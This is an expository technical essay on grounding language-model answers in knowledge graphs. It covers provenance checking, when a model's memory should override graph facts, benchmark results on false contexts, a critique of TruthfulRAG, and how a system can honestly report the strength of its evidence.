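A reference for every stored fact is of little use if the user doesn't receive the facts that decide the answer. Nasir and colleagues' system, OntoKG-EQ, checks each finding against the whole graph, against the observations recorded as its support, and against the evidence that reaches the user. Each check can come out positive, false or unknown. Because the checks are separate, a fact elsewhere in the graph can't make up for one missing from the user's evidence. After the researchers restored the missing volume figures in two of their 21 financial findings, the evidence was sufficient for all 21.

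For the waiting times in England, they also recalculated the results from the publisher's workbook, and these matched for all 532 providers with figures. They recorded the provider without a figure as unavailable. Entering a zero would have wrongly counted it as missing the 92% threshold.

This establishes that the results follow from the published figures and that the graph reproduces those figures correctly, but it can't show whether the providers reported their waiting times correctly. Nasir and colleagues state that a record of where a value came from doesn't make the value true. They found scaling errors when they audited the sources of their financial data.

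A source can also be genuine without supporting the claim beside it. One of their findings is that an Indonesian company's shares outperformed the market, and the evidence includes a link to an official company disclosure. The disclosure provides context but doesn't establish the share returns, which came from a workbook. A reader who saw the link might easily assume that the disclosure confirmed the returns.

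### The case for staying with the graph

Some false facts will pass every check, so developers must decide what the model should do when a triple contradicts what it learned in training. One position is that it should always follow the triple. Someone can then trace a wrong answer to a particular fact and correct it for every later user. That correction might have no effect if the model is allowed to override the graph.

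This position is strongest for facts that changed recently. Letting an old memory of the kuna override the graph would undo the update that the graph was there to provide. Private facts are similar, because a model has no reliable memory of who approves purchases at a particular company. If its answer contradicts the company's graph, that answer is almost certainly a guess.

Strict adherence also makes the model repeat errors that it could have detected. Following the data is a poor defense for giving a drug dose that is ten times too high.

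### Trusting the context only when warranted

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, propose that a model should weigh its confidence in the supplied context against its confidence in its own knowledge. They call this situated faithfulness, though it is a standard of accuracy. A model meets it by answering correctly whether the context is right or wrong, so its answer may contradict the context.

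They gave models each question twice, once with a correct document and once with a false one. Let *A*ₜ be the accuracy with correct documents and *A*_f the accuracy with false ones. Their overall score is

SF = (*A*ₜ + *A*_f) / 2

A false document can't help a model answer a question it can't answer from memory, so the model's accuracy from memory is treated as the upper limit for *A*_f.

In one method, the model answers first from memory and then from the document, compares the evidence for the two answers, and chooses one. Another method applies a fixed rule, such as using the answer from memory if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold. Comparing the evidence worked well for GPT-4o mini, but the rule worked better for the smaller Llama-3-8B. In one case, a false document named Philadelphia as the city where Richard Daley was mayor for 21 years. Llama correctly recalled that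 Daley had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, then answered "Philadelphia" anyway because the document was so detailed.

These are GPT-4o mini's results with an ordinary prompt and with the comparing method. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with correct documents, then with false documents. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Question set | Ordinary prompt | Comparing method | Break-even share of correct documents |
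|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 96.3 / 2.3 | 82.7 / 47.0 | 77% |
| NaturalQA | 88.7 / 10.3 | 80.3 / 51.0 | 83% |
| PopQA | 97.7 / 11.0 | 93.0 / 51.0 | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 96.0 / 12.3 | 92.3 / 71.3 | 94% |

With the ordinary prompt, the model followed most of the false documents. The comparing method corrected many of those answers but lost some correct answers in cases where the document was right. This loss was largest on FreshQA, which has many questions about facts that change.

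The overall score gives false documents the same weight as correct ones, as if half of all documents were wrong. On FreshQA, the comparing method raises it from 49.3 to 64.9. But suppose 95% of the documents are correct. The ordinary prompt would then answer 91.6% of the questions correctly and the comparing method only 80.9%. The two are equal when

*c* × 13.6 = (1 − *c*) × 44.7

where *c* is the share of correct documents, 13.6 is the loss in points with correct documents and 44.7 the gain with false ones. This gives *c* = 0.77, and the other break-even shares come from the same calculation.

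On a graph that is 99% accurate, both triples of a two-hop path are true about 98% of the time, so following the graph would do better on all four question sets. At 85%, the figure for the DBpedia sample, both are true only about 72% of the time, and the comparing method would do better on all four. These comparisons are rough because the tests used text documents, an older model and deliberately false contexts. An outdated address may be harder to recognize than an error that another model invented.

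### When an override improves accuracy

The effect of any override rule depends only on the questions where the system uses it. Let *o* be the share of all questions on which memory overrides the graph. Among those questions, let *m* be the share that memory gets right and *g* the share that the graph gets right. Then

change in accuracy = *o* × (*m* − *g*)

Overriding helps only if *m* is greater than *g*. How accurate the graph or the model is on other questions makes no difference.

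Suppose a graph gives the right answer to 950 of 1,000 questions and the model's memory to 800, with independent errors. A system that uses the answer from memory whenever the two disagree is always answering from memory, so it gets 800 right, 150 fewer than the graph alone. It corrects the graph's answer on 40 questions but replaces a correct answer with a wrong one on 190.

Now suppose the system overrides the graph only on 200 questions where the model is very confident, and the model's memory is right on 99% of these while the graph is still right on 95%. Memory would correct about ten of the graph's errors and replace about two correct answers with wrong ones. The number of correct answers would rise from 950 to about 958, even though the model is much less accurate than the graph overall.

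The same rule fails if the confident answers are out of date. If the model's memory is right on only half of the 200 questions, overriding the graph fixes about five wrong answers and replaces about 95 correct ones with errors, so the total falls to about 860. Confidence can't be used to tell which case applies, because a model can be just as sure of a fact that changed after its training. A sensible rule would therefore also depend on the kind of fact, since overriding the graph is more defensible for the year of a famous battle than for the name of a chief executive.

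A developer can estimate *m* and *g* by having people check a sample of the questions on which the system would override, but not by using an answer key derived from the same graph.

### Siding with the source

The name *TruthfulRAG* suggests a system that works out which side of a conflict is true. In fact, Liu, Shang and Zhang, in *TruthfulRAG*, detect conflicts with the model's memory and resolve them in favor of the source. The system extracts triples from retrieved text, finds relevant paths of up to two hops and measures how each path affects the model's uncertainty. It uses entropy, which is low if the model gives nearly all the probability to one word and high if it spreads the probability over many. For a path *p*,

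Δ*H*ₚ = *H*(answer with *p*) − *H*(answer from memory)

If Δ*H*ₚ is above a threshold, the system treats the path as a correction of the model's memory and keeps it. The model then answers from the kept paths.

The method does not check whether its source is right. Suppose a model has high confidence that France uses the euro, and a path that gives the French franc greatly lowers that confidence. The system will keep the false path because it conflicts with the model's memory. It would drop a true path that confirmed the euro, since that path would not raise the model's uncertainty.

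Entropy is also an imperfect sign of conflict. If the path completely changes the model's answer, the model may give the franc as high a probability as it had given the euro, and Δ*H*ₚ will be near zero. If the model divides its probability between exactly two words, the entropy is at most 1 bit. The threshold for GPT-4o-mini is 1, so a one-word choice between the euro and the franc could never exceed it.

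*TruthfulRAG* did improve accuracy. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, GPT-4o-mini answered 43.4% correctly from memory, 67.3% with ordinary retrieval and 85.0% with *TruthfulRAG*. Sources are usually more current than memory on such questions, so it makes sense to prefer them. But the entropy filter contributed little to the gain, since the score was 84.1% without it.

FaithEval, another of the tests, includes deliberately false contexts. *TruthfulRAG* raised the score there from 61.3% to 69.5%, while the model alone scored 4.6%. When a context is false, the expected answer is the one that matches it, so part of this gain comes from following false statements. Liu and colleagues call their measure factual accuracy, but on these questions it is closer to what Dell'Oro measured as adherence.

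### What a system can honestly tell its user

A system can keep its answer tied to the graph and report how strong the evidence is, rather than silently choosing between the graph and the model's memory. Suppose someone asks where Roku has its headquarters, and the graph still has the old address. An honest answer would be "The graph states that Roku's headquarters are in Los Gatos", followed by the source and the date when someone last checked it. That statement is true even though the address is wrong, and a user who saw an old date would know to check again.

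For each triple an answer depends on, a program should copy the source and date directly from the graph, because a model that writes its own citations may invent them. A recent reference for one triple doesn't make up for an old one elsewhere on the path. The answer should also mark any triple that has no reference.

If a second source gives San Jose, the system can report both values with their dates. It can also report that the model's answer from memory is different, but that answer has no source or date, so the difference is only a reason to check further. If the system warned users about every such difference, they would soon learn to ignore the warnings. In the example with 1,000 questions, the answers from memory and from the graph differ on at least 230, and the graph's answer is correct on 190 of these. Warnings would be more useful if they were limited to cases where the model is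 confident in its different answer, or to conflicts between two dated sources. Sending the warnings to the graph's editors would let them correct the stored fact.

When the graph has no relevant fact, the honest answer is "not recorded". For Maria's children, the system could reply that the graph lists Ana and Ben but doesn't indicate whether the list is complete. That answer is true even though Clara is missing from the graph, and it lets the user know that there may be another child.
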